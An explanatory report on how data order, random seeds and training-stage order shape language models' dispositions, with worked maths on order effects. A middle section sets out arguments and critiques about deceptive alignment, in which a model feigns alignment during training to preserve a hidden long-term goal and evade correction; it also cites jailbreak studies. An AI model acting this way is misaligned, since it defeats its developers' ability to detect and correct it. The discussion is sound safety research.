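# How training order and random seeds shape the dispositions of language models

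## What does it mean for a trained model to depend on its path?

Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's behaviour depends on the course of its training, and not only on the data, the architecture and the objective. Developers train a large language model to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, then train it further until it works as an assistant. Two models trained on the same data with the same design can still behave differently if the data came in a different order, the training started from different random numbers, or the developer arranged the stages differently.

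### How developers train a language model

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the network uses to turn input text into probabilities. They start out random. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which is a number for how badly the model predicts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an illustration. Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really comes next, so it is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". (Models in fact predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

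The training program takes the text in batches. For each batch it computes the average loss and then the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space where the loss rises fastest. It moves the weights a small step the opposite way and takes the next batch. In its simplest form the step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla L(\theta_k; B_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights at step $k$, $B_k$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it later. The gradient depends on the current weights, and so on every earlier batch, which is how order can matter at all.

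Developers normally shuffle the data before splitting it into batches. A random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and this shuffle. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It produces a base model. For Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of a "midtraining" mix chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For the larger model, all of this took about 47 days, and everything after it took about nine.

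A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not respond to a request as an assistant would. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example from early work with GPT in their chapter on post-training, which covers all the stages after the base model is trained. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a plausible continuation of the text but useless as an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example requests with good answers. It uses the same next-word loss as before, though developers typically count it only over the words of the answer.

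Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In one of the textbook's pairs, about garlic as a remedy for colds, the preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected answer is that it is perhaps one of the best natural antibiotics. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common form, the developer trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on human preferences and then uses its scores to train the language model.

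RLHF is one kind of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. *WildTrace* (2026) describes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rates each answer relative to the others in its group.

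Developers run these stages in different orders, although textbooks present them in a fixed one. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO, and then RL, while Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, RL, DPO, and then a final alignment stage.

### Ability and disposition

In this report, a disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests, whereas a capability is what the model is able to do. A model that can explain how to make a weapon may refuse to do so nearly always, or only when the request is blunt. A single answer is weak evidence of a disposition, because models choose their words partly at random. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, therefore collected 20 answers from each model to every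 prompt and recorded the share that were not refusals. Their main set contained 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that phrase a harmful request in a way designed to get past a refusal.

Equal test scores don't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives an example using models trained to judge strings of brackets. A model could learn a nesting rule, which accepts a string if every bracket closes properly, as in "(())", or a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, including "))((". The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers but don't nest properly. A model using either rule can get everything right on a test without such strings, but on a test made up entirely of them, a model with the nesting rule scores 100% and a model with the counting rule scores 0%.

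The logic of the bracket example carries over to values, though the two are very different. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term *underspecification* for this situation. Many settings of the weights reach an equally low loss on the training data but treat unfamiliar inputs differently, so something other than the loss decides which solution a run reaches. The path may play this role, and so may a built-in bias of the training method toward certain solutions. If that bias is strong enough, every run will reach the same solution whatever path it takes.

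### Two questions about prediction

The 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training, including how learning unfolds during the run. The definition covers random seeds and small differences in implementation between two laboratories that follow roughly the same approach. The post was written with alignment in mind, since the usefulness of checking a half-trained model depends on how path-dependent training is.

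The post describes two extremes. With maximum path dependence, what a network learns early differs from run to run and is never deleted, so it shapes everything that comes later. With minimum path dependence, late training often replaces the early machinery, and all runs converge on much the same result. Most of this can be put as two questions:

1. How well do a model's properties in the middle of a run predict its properties at the end?
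2. How well does one finished run predict another with slightly different settings?

The post's example of an RL agent that ends up pursuing the wrong goal in half of all runs shows how they differ. Knowing how one run ended doesn't help predict how the next will end, but it may still be possible to predict a run's outcome by pausing it early and inspecting the agent.

If path dependence is a single scale, the two kinds of predictability should trade off. When early differences persist, the middle of a run should be informative about how that run ends, and other runs should not be. The post leaves open whether this trade-off exists, and it isn't logically necessary. Both predictions would succeed if every run learned the same things early and kept them, and both would fail if runs stayed alike for a long time and diverged near the end.

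The answer to the second question also depends on when in training the models are compared and how large they are. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how far apart the next-word probabilities of differently seeded models were during training. The models converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except for the smaller ones, which never reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster. Two models trained with different seeds can therefore look more different midway through training than at the end. This is evidence about word prediction, though, and a small average difference in word probabilities could still hide a large difference on the few prompts that a model might refuse.

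A commenter on the post objected to the idea of a high- or low-path-dependence "world", since some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not. That seems right, and it probably applies to dispositions too. A model's politeness and its refusals need not be equally sensitive to the path.

### Four comparisons

Experiments on path dependence change different things and are easy to mistake for one another. Four comparisons cover most of them.

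A developer can repeat a training run with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed. What the seed controls depends on the stage. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a new pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, while a new post-training seed changes only the order of the examples, because the starting weights come from the base model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results that separate the two sources, using fifteen small models, five for each way of varying the seed. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and simply added up, the figure for both would have been about 0.0105. Five runs for each are too few to draw conclusions from that gap, but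 either source alone seems to produce most of the spread.

The compute required limits this kind of evidence. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs at 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours of GPU time. Their own models have at most 1 billion parameters.

A developer can choose the order of the training data without changing the data. For example, they might put all the safety examples in the first tenth of pretraining, put them all in the last tenth, or spread them evenly. Every document would appear the same number of times in each version.

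Changing the amount of data is different from changing its order. Suppose the Olmo 3 developers found that their model refused more often after midtraining than before it. This would be little evidence about the effect of order, because the later model has also trained on 100 billion extra tokens of a different kind. To test for order, they would have to mix those same tokens into the earlier text, train for the same total number of steps, and compare the two finished models. Many claims that "early" or "late" data matters rest on experiments where the early or late version also had more of that data.

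**Same stages, different order.** *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a template for this comparison. The study trains the same language models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. SFT always comes first because it teaches the answer format that the later stages and the evaluation need. OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 were also trained with DPO and RL in different orders, but comparing them would not isolate the effect of order because their data and base models differ too.

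Even a careful swap changes some of the data as well as its order. The training data in RL includes the model's own answers, and a model that has already been through DPO will give different ones, even if the prompts and the reward stay the same. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the general point that in RL the model shapes the data as well as being shaped by it.

Rerunning training with the same seed on real hardware usually doesn't produce an identical model, mainly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums across thousands of parallel units and combine the parts in an order that varies with the hardware.

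Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list further causes. Different kinds of chip generate different random numbers from the same seed, and with ordinary software, changing the number of processors changes the order of the batches. They also distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result bit for bit on different hardware. Their 1-billion-parameter model is reproducible only because they took three steps that ordinary training runs omit: they fixed the order of every sum, made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and defined the data as one stream independent of the machines.

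Differences in the last digit can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and continued training both with all other randomness identical. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were far more stable than freshly initialised ones.

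They measured weights, losses and internal activations, not dispositions. Chang and colleagues tested a disposition directly by pretraining one model twice more from its original seed, giving all the versions the same safety training, and checking whether the same jailbreaks worked on each. Across prompts, success rates correlated at 0.844 between runs from the same seed, 0.814 between runs from different seeds, and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their post-training seed. So at least in these small models, pretraining again from the same seed did not come close to reproducing the same model.

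### Chance and choice

The new seed and the same-seed rerun both measure run-to-run variation, meaning differences between models trained by the same recipe when only chance differs. The chosen order, and in a looser sense the rearranged stages, test for a systematic order effect, meaning a repeatable difference in behaviour caused by the order in which the same data is presented. The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. For instance, *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines "data order noise" as the spread in final scores when the order of the sampled documents changes. This counts as run-to-run variation because, although the order varies, nobody has picked it for its effect.

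One can write a single run's behaviour, such as its refusal rate, as $y = m_{\text{order}} + e$, where $m_{\text{order}}$ is the average over many runs with that training order and $e$ is the run's random deviation from that average. Run-to-run variation is the spread of $e$, and the systematic effect of order A against order B is $m_A - m_B$. Either can be large while the other is zero. If every run refuses 80% of harmful requests when the safety data comes last and 60% when it comes first, order has a large effect and the seed has none. If refusal rates scatter between 60% and 90% under both orders, with the same average, the seed matters and a developer gains nothing by choosing the order.

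A recipe can give the same result under many random shuffles and still be sensitive to order, because random shuffles nearly always spread each kind of data fairly evenly over the run. If ten of 1,000 examples concern safety, the chance that a shuffle puts all ten at the end is about 1 in 2.6 × 10²³. Testing more seeds would not realistically produce that order, but a developer can set it up in a minute.

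Conversely, large differences between seeds show that the training recipe doesn't settle the outcome, but they don't show that anyone knows how to steer it. A developer could train several models and keep the best one without being able to control how any of them turns out. Comparing a single run of order A with a single run of order B can't separate the effect of order from chance, because the difference between them contains both $m_A - m_B$ and random variation from both runs. Separating these takes several seeds for each order.

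## Why would path dependence matter for alignment?

The 2022 post on path dependence followed a talk by its co-author Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that ordinary training would probably produce models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. He made the case twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low.

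A deceptively aligned model deliberately looks aligned in training so that its real goal survives and it can pursue that goal later. This is narrower than dishonesty, which doesn't require a plan. For example, a language model may copy a common programming mistake even though it could write the correct code.

A developer cannot tell from behaviour in training which kind of model they have, since both kinds behave well, as with the brackets, where two rules gave the same answers on the training data. Hubinger also assumes that developers keep correcting a model in training until it can do well only if it fully understands what they want. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained an agent in a video game where a gold coin always lay at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to head for the edge. They could correct this by moving the coin.

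Hubinger considers three kinds of model that would pass. An internally aligned model shares the developers' goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and plays along. He borrows a comparison to three people who follow the Bible perfectly: Jesus, who already wants what God wants; Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the text turns out to require; and Blaise Pascal, who wants to stay out of hell.

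### If the path matters

For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes gradient descent could take to each kind of model. A route is more likely if it is short and each step greatly improves performance.

All the routes start from a model with proxies, which are rough goals that usually correlate with success, such as heading for the edge of the screen. As the model learns about the world, it eventually learns that it is in training.

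Training produces internal alignment only if it perfects the proxies before the model learns that fact. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because better proxies and better world knowledge both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve them together. If one improves faster, he expects it to be world knowledge. He thinks very simple objectives, such as predicting text, may be an exception. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) judged the case for deceptive alignment substantially weaker for models that only predict.

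The model will then probably know more about the developers' aims than its proxies reflect. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang. Training could close it by replacing the proxies with a pointer to what the model knows about those aims, which would make it corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but if people raise it, it follows them. Each similar error in the model's pointer lowers performance until later examples correct it.

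Training could also keep the model's proxy goals but remove their time limit. If a model's goal is to collect gold coins indefinitely, and it has learned that training will change it if it performs badly, it has a reason to do what training rewards now and collect coins later. It can already plan, so it needs no other change to act this way. It then uses everything it has learned about the developers' aims, and its performance no longer depends on what its own goal is, so the gradient no longer corrects that goal.

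This version assumes that the model learns about its training before it acquires good goals, that the time limit on its goal is easy to remove, and that the resulting goal then stays in place. Critics have questioned all three assumptions.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, agrees that order is crucial but expects the opposite order. Pretraining should give a model usable concepts of following instructions and behaving ethically before it has any goals about the world. Fine-tuning then only has to attach the model's goals to those concepts. The concepts may be flawed, but a model that aims to do what it thinks the developers want has no reason to deceive them, and further training can improve its understanding of what they want. Wheaton's estimate excludes models that seek reward directly and might manipulate people to get it. His argument also depends on having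 plenty of pretraining data, so it is less applicable to an agent that learns everything through RL.

Wheaton doubted that pretraining would teach a model about its own situation. A later comment on Hubinger's talk cites research on models that detect when they are being evaluated. This research supports Hubinger's view that models will gain such knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether they gain it before or after they acquire good goals.

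In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that gradient descent could easily remove the time limit, because training moves by tiny steps and each has to improve the reward. Caring about coins for slightly longer may bring none of the benefit of caring about them forever, in which case gradient descent would never push the model in that direction. Kirk, commenting on the talk, made the related objection that if the model already has a complete representation of the training objective, making that objective its goal should be about as easy as making the old goal long-term.

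Carlsmith doesn't think these objections are decisive. Many long-term goals would lead a model to play along with training, so one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has. But a good goal may also be close, because training has been pushing the model towards one. He also questions whether a deceptive goal would stay the same, since a goal could drift once it no longer affects performance.

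### If every run ends in much the same place

When path dependence is low, we can compare the finished models without considering how training reached them. Hubinger asks which kind of model the training method favours, and considers two biases. One is towards simplicity, meaning a short program could describe the algorithm in the weights. The other is towards speed, meaning the algorithm takes little computation to run.

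He divides the length of the description into three parts, which one can write as

$$C = C_{\text{world}} + C_{\text{planning}} + C_{\text{goal}}$$

All three kinds of model need much the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ in their goals. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify a correct pointer to what they want. A deceptive model can use the simplest long-term goal available, which doesn't need to become more complicated when the developers' aims do. Hubinger also frames this as a counting argument, in which only about one goal matches the developers' exactly, but a huge number of long-term goals would lead a model to act as if it were aligned.

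If each extra bit of description halves a solution's probability, a 10-bit advantage for deception means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Hubinger thinks developers might overcome a gap of that size fairly easily, but a 10,000-bit gap could require a fundamental change in how they train models. He doesn't know how large the gap is.

A bias toward fast computation works against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to work out that playing along serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on this. In an experiment with translation models of different sizes, the smallest ones that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He takes this as evidence that a strong bias toward speed would hurt performance too much.

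Kirk disputes the claim that a deceptive model's goal would be shorter to specify than an aligned model's. To do well, a deceptive model must represent the training objective somewhere in its world knowledge. An aligned model with the same knowledge could simply refer to that representation, so its goal might be just as short. This is a serious problem for Hubinger, because his own argument assumes that the models share their world knowledge. He can reply that a correct pointer still adds some length, but the advantage of deception then looks much smaller. Carlsmith reasons similarly and guesses that the burden of the extra reasoning deception requires outweighs this advantage.

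Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They compare it to arguing that neural networks should fail on new data because so many of the functions that fit the training data would fail there, which is not what happens in practice. Carlsmith also criticizes the argument, using a hypothetical case with $2^{100}$ deceptive goals for every non-deceptive one. If each training step can halve the options, 100 steps are enough to overcome the imbalance, and a large run has far more. He keeps a looser version, in which deception deserves real weight because there are many routes to it, unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it.

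The resulting estimates differ widely. Hubinger gave about 90% that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers kept scaling RL in complex environments, but warned against taking his numbers too seriously. Carlsmith gave about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans, after pretraining and RLHF. Wheaton put deceptive alignment below 1%, and Belrose and Pope suggested 0.1% or less for scheming that arises spontaneously. These estimates assume different conditions, and all of them are judgements about premises rather than measurements.

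Path dependence matters more to Carlsmith's view of deception than to Hubinger's. Carlsmith thinks a direct comparison of finished models favours the non-deceptive ones. He thinks deception is most likely to arise when training produces a bad goal early and gets stuck with it, which requires path dependence. He guesses that training is path dependent. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected deception either way.

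### Learning order and data order

Hubinger's argument is about the order in which a model learns things, not the order in which developers present the data. A commenter pointed out that data order may not matter at all under the talk's assumptions. As the commenter reads them, each step lowers the loss over all the training data, and training never moves a model between solutions with equal loss. The update rule from earlier would then use the whole dataset instead of a batch, so reshuffling the data would change nothing. Different data or different starting weights could still produce a different model.

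The commenter is right about this idealised case. Real training uses small batches, and each stage has its own data, so no single step lowers the loss over all the training data. Data order can therefore matter in practice, but Hubinger's argument, even if correct, gives no reason to think that moving the safety data would change a model's dispositions.

### What developers could rely on

High path dependence would make it more useful to check a model partway through training. Suppose a tool can confirm that a question-answering model answers honestly, but only while the model is fairly simple. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, the result has a good chance of still holding for the finished model if path dependence is high. If path dependence is low, late training may reorganise the model and make the earlier check useless.

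Because of this persistence, Hubinger would inspect and correct a model's proxies early, before it has a reason to hide them. He is pessimistic about waiting until the model is deceptive. Developers might catch it by giving it a fake opportunity to misbehave, but he expects retraining to make it more cautious instead of honest.

Path dependence also affects whether corrections last. The post raises the possibility that mid-run adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make the model fail, adds only "shallow patches" that later training erases. High path dependence makes both early interventions and early mistakes more likely to last.

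With high path dependence, two laboratories could follow similar recipes and get models with different dispositions because of small differences in implementation, so copying a safe recipe might require great precision. If alignment and capability depend on the same details, though, a laboratory that gets those details wrong will also get a less capable model, and will probably notice. With low path dependence, similar recipes should give similar models, although they could all share the same flaw.

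High path dependence also makes it hard to build an ideal prior, meaning a pure preference for one kind of solution, such as the one with the smallest circuits or the shortest running time. A solution to alignment might need such a prior. But training may be unable to reach the preferred solution, or other features that perform the same function may develop faster and replace it. Low path dependence would make such priors easier to approximate.

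### Claims that experiments can test

The post breaks path dependence into component claims, six of which appear below as predictions. A circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job.

| Claim | Test | Prediction if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Train with several random seeds | The finished models generalise differently or work differently inside |
| Distinct clusters | Compare many runs on one narrow property, such as five related yes-or-no questions | Each model answers all five "yes" or all five "no", with no mixtures |
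| Stability of clusters | Push the weights part of the way towards another cluster, then resume training | A small push fades away, while a large enough one switches the model for good |
| Predictive power of the mid-training model | Pause a run and forecast a property of the finished model | The forecast is usually right |
| Sensitivity to early intervention | Add a few special examples or a little human feedback early on | The finished model differs from one without the intervention |
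| Survival of circuits | Follow early circuits through the rest of training | They keep doing the same jobs |

The last claim would fail badly if a general problem-solving circuit appeared late in training and replaced many of the specialised ones.

The post suggests, without proof, that these properties go together. Carlsmith declines to assume this and gives path dependence little weight as a single concept. He separates the effects of new starting weights, small changes to the setup, and having to build a model step by step. If training worked like drawing random networks until one fitted the data, two runs could produce very different models even though the intermediate steps explained none of the difference. Differences between seeds are therefore weak evidence that the course of training matters.

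A comment on the post raises the opposite possibility, that all but about one in $10^{15}$ random starts might lead to the same result, while a simple early intervention reliably produces one of the exceptions. Testing more seeds would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal the effects of data orders that random shuffles almost never produce. Another commenter accepted that this could happen but wouldn't call it path dependence.

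In the same thread, someone replying to the objection that training processes differ suggested treating path dependence as something developers can influence. For example, a developer with a reliable way to check a model midway through training would have reason to prefer a process in which early structure survives later training. One commenter expects RL to be especially path-dependent because the model's behaviour influences its training data.

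## Why does reordering the same data change the model?

Order can matter because each batch's gradient depends on the weights, which earlier batches have already changed. For two small steps, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the difference in final weights between the two orders.

### Two steps in two orders

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one gradient step on data source A and then one on data source B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The first step moves the weights to $\theta - \eta g_A$. The second step uses B's gradient at that new point, which is approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Here $H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Together the two steps give

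$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

Taking B first gives the same expression, except that the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$. Everything else cancels in the difference:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

The expression in parentheses, called a Lie bracket, compares how far a step on A shifts B's gradient with how far a step on B shifts A's. The last term collects the remaining effects, which shrink with the cube of the learning rate. The gap itself shrinks roughly with the square, so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves the formula for small steps on losses whose curvature doesn't change abruptly near the starting weights.

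Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$. A's loss is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and B's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The weight starts halfway between them at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1.

- **A then B:** A's gradient is 0.5, so the first step moves the weight to 0.45. B's gradient there is −0.55, and the second step moves it to 0.505.
- **B then A:** B's gradient is −0.5, so the first step moves the weight to 0.55. A's gradient there is 0.55, and the second step moves it to 0.495.

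The gap is 0.01, which matches the formula, since both second derivatives are 1, the bracket is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and $\eta^2$ is 0.01. Each order ends nearer the minimum of the source that came last, because the first step moved the weight away from that minimum and so made the second source's gradient slightly larger.

With many weights, training order can matter even when A and B have the same minimum, which can't happen with one weight and losses of this shape. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) works through the general quadratic case, where each source has a matrix of curvatures. If multiplying the two matrices in opposite orders gives different results, training order can matter despite the shared minimum. The size of the gap then also depends on where training starts.

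### What optimiser memory adds

The rule in the example is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers of language models more often use an optimiser with memory, such as AdamW, whose steps depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The simplest kind of memory is momentum. The optimiser keeps a buffer $m$, a running average of recent gradients, and steps along the buffer:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m$$

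With the same two losses and a buffer that starts at zero, training on A first brings the buffer to 0.05 and the weight to 0.495. B's gradient there is −0.505, so the buffer becomes 0.045 − 0.0505 = −0.0055 and the weight ends at 0.49555. In the opposite order, the weight ends at 0.50445. In both orders, the weight now ends nearer the minimum of the source that came first.

This happens because momentum spreads each gradient over many steps. After two steps, the optimiser has applied 19% of the first gradient but only 10% of the second. The two gradients are equally strong at the start, so the model has moved further along the first. This imbalance arises even without curvature, and it is proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. If the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap without momentum shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the gap with momentum shrinks only from 0.0089 to about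 0.0009.

The reversal occurs only if training stops at that point. If the optimiser kept applying what was left in its buffer, without new gradients, it would eventually apply both gradients in full, and the source that came last would be ahead again.

| Update rule | A then B | B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.505 | 0.495 | +0.01 |
| Momentum, after two steps | 0.49555 | 0.50445 | −0.0089 |
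| Momentum, after the buffer empties | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | +0.001 |

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a general version that covers AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and counts its steps to correct for the averages starting at zero. The averages and the count update at every step, however small the learning rate. Over a fixed number of steps from a given state, reordering the same batches changes the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta$, unless the contributions happen to cancel. For SGD, the part proportional to $\eta$ always cancels, leaving the bracket.

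To test this, Sweeney partly trained Pythia-1B, an open language model, and saved its weights and the optimiser's memory. He then replayed the same 16 batches from that state in many orders and at several learning rates $\eta$. The variance across orders should grow as $\eta^2$ if the effect of order is proportional to $\eta$, and as $\eta^4$ if the effect is proportional to $\eta^2$, which would give slopes of 2 and 4 on a log-log plot. The measured slopes were 2.00 for momentum, 1.83 for AdamW and 4.00 for SGD.

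In a control experiment, the optimiser's memory grew longer as the learning rate shrank, and the average gap between two orders went back to scaling almost as $\eta^2$, which supports memory as the cause. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) reports that, in related experiments on image models, clearing the optimiser's buffers removed the sensitivity to order that came from them. A developer who rearranges training stages should therefore record whether the optimiser was reset between them. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that research reports often omit this.

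The theorem treats the gradients as if they stayed fixed during the window. This approximation gets less accurate as the window lengthens, at a rate that depends on the model and the data. The theorem therefore applies to short stretches of fine-tuning, though the noise it describes can be large enough to reverse the result of a close comparison between two training recipes.

### Predicting the better order

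The bracket can also forecast which order is better for some target, such as the loss on a third dataset E. Multiplying the bracket by E's gradient gives

$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2 \, g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

A negative value means that A then B should give the lower loss. In the one-weight example, if the target is B, the forecast is 0.01 × (−0.5) = −0.005. The actual losses under plain SGD are 0.1225 for A then B and 0.1275 for B then A, a difference that matches the forecast.

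To test the forecast on real models, Sweeney used 17 kinds of text, including legal documents, code and Wikipedia. For each target, he drew pairs of other sources, trained on each pair in both orders, and checked whether the forecast had correctly predicted which order would give the lower loss on held-out text. Across four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the forecast was right in 82% to 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments trained only parts of the final layer, and the score gives equal weight to small and large differences in loss.

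The forecast comes from the starting weights, so it gets less accurate as training moves away from them. In a larger set of trials on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 93.0% after one step per source to 81.5% after 20 and 65.3% after 50. In post-training, it fell from about 98% for SFT and 99% for DPO after one step per source to between 72% and 73% for both after 20. With AdamW, which is much closer to what developers use, the forecast derived for SGD was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps, barely better than guessing.

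In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) also found that the formula's accuracy did not hold across separate samples of data. On nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters, the formula matched the measured gap almost perfectly, at a median ratio of 1.002, when they used the same small batches to compute the bracket and to train. In a harder, preregistered test, they computed the bracket on one sample, trained on a second and measured the effects on a third, but the bracket did not predict those effects.

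Sweeney had also measured losses on held-out text, so the separate training sample may explain the different result. But the bracket doesn't depend entirely on the batch. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) used it to list the 20 vocabulary tokens that swapping sources should affect most. When he recomputed the bracket on separate batches, most of the same tokens reappeared. He also found that the trace the order leaves in the weights fades with further training.

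Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the step size at which order became noticeable varied by a factor of about 1,000 across models and pairs of tasks, so there is no universal learning rate below which order becomes negligible. In over a third of the combinations, order already mattered at step sizes where the effect of a single update was still easy to predict.

A two-step formula can sometimes be informative about hundreds of steps. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small networks on pairs of image tasks, with roughly 400 steps on the second task. When the networks had learned the first task well, the bracket measured early in the second task predicted the ranking of the eventual order gaps fairly well, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.83. When they had only half learned the first task, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29.

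Kwapong also compared order effects with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Training on B after A raised A's loss by almost exactly the difference in A's loss between the two orders. This is close to true by construction, because a network that learns A last ends near the best weights for A. The difference between the orders is therefore mostly the forgetting caused by training on B second.

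### When order effects add up

A long run contains many pairs of steps, so the total effect of their order depends on whether the individual effects point the same way. Ten thousand effects of size 1 add up to 10,000 if they all point in one direction, but typically to only about 100 if their directions are random. Regular shuffling makes random directions likely. Sweeney applies the same reasoning to successive windows of training with AdamW, where independent shuffles spread the outcomes slowly, while a repeated order can push steadily in one direction. His calculation assumes that the influence of earlier windows fades, and he did not test it over a full run.

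In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) makes the bolder claim that a network can learn from the order of its examples. He trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, so sums wrap around at 9,973 as hours do at 12 on a clock. The training set held 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Every version of the experiment used the same pairs, starting weights and settings.

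When LeDoux reshuffled the training pairs on each pass through the data, the network memorised them but answered only 0.30% of new pairs correctly after 5,000 passes. When he instead ordered the pairs at a regular stride of 99 and repeated that order on every pass, it answered 99.5% of new pairs correctly after 487 passes. With a single random shuffle repeated on every pass, it also reached 99.5%, after 659 passes. When the pairs were sorted by their answers, the network did no better than chance.

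The network's internal representation is the best evidence that it learned from the order. It solved the task by representing numbers as waves. After training on the regular pattern, its basic frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by the stride of 99, rounded to a whole number. The same frequency appeared with all six seeds he tried, although each gave different starting weights and a different sample of pairs. No single example contains the stride, so the network must have learned it from the order of the examples.

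LeDoux also tried to measure how much of the gradient came from order. He ran three reshuffled passes from the same weights and averaged their gradients to estimate the part that doesn't depend on order. By this measure, order accounted for 83% to 89% of the gradient over a pass, even with ordinary shuffling. Most of that component is noise that later shuffles cancel, and its share was just as large in the run that failed to generalise, so these percentages don't measure how much of what a network learns is determined by order.

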